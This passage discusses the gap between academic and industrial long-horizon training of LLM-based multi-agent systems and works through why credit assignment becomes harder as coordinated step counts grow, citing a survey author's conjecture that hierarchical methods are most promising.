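In a survey of multi-agent systems, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, the same author (Zhang, 2026) finds that academic methods mostly run for 10 to 100 steps. Moonshot AI reports up to 1,500 coordinated steps for Kimi K2.5 and 4,000 for K2.6. These figures describe what the systems can do in use, and the training runs may have been shorter. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no open academic method in his collection with reported training at such lengths.

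The gap is smaller for an individual sub-agent. If 4,000 steps were split evenly among K2.6's maximum of 300 sub-agents, each would take about 13. The harder problem is deciding how much credit the orchestrator and each sub-agent should get for one shared result.

If each decision's effect on the final reward is inversely proportional to the number of decisions, going from 100 steps to 4,000 makes each effect 40 times smaller. Detecting it from the final reward alone then takes about 1,600 times as many attempts. Real tasks won't follow this rule exactly, since a few decisions may matter far more than the rest. Reruns also take more steps when attempts are longer. Restarting from the middle of a 4,000-step attempt takes another 2,000 steps, so measuring the credit for one decision with 100 pairs of reruns would take 400,000 steps.

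In his survey of credit assignment, Zhang conjectures that hierarchical methods are the most promising approach for very long tasks. But he notes that current hierarchies usually have only two levels, which may be too few.
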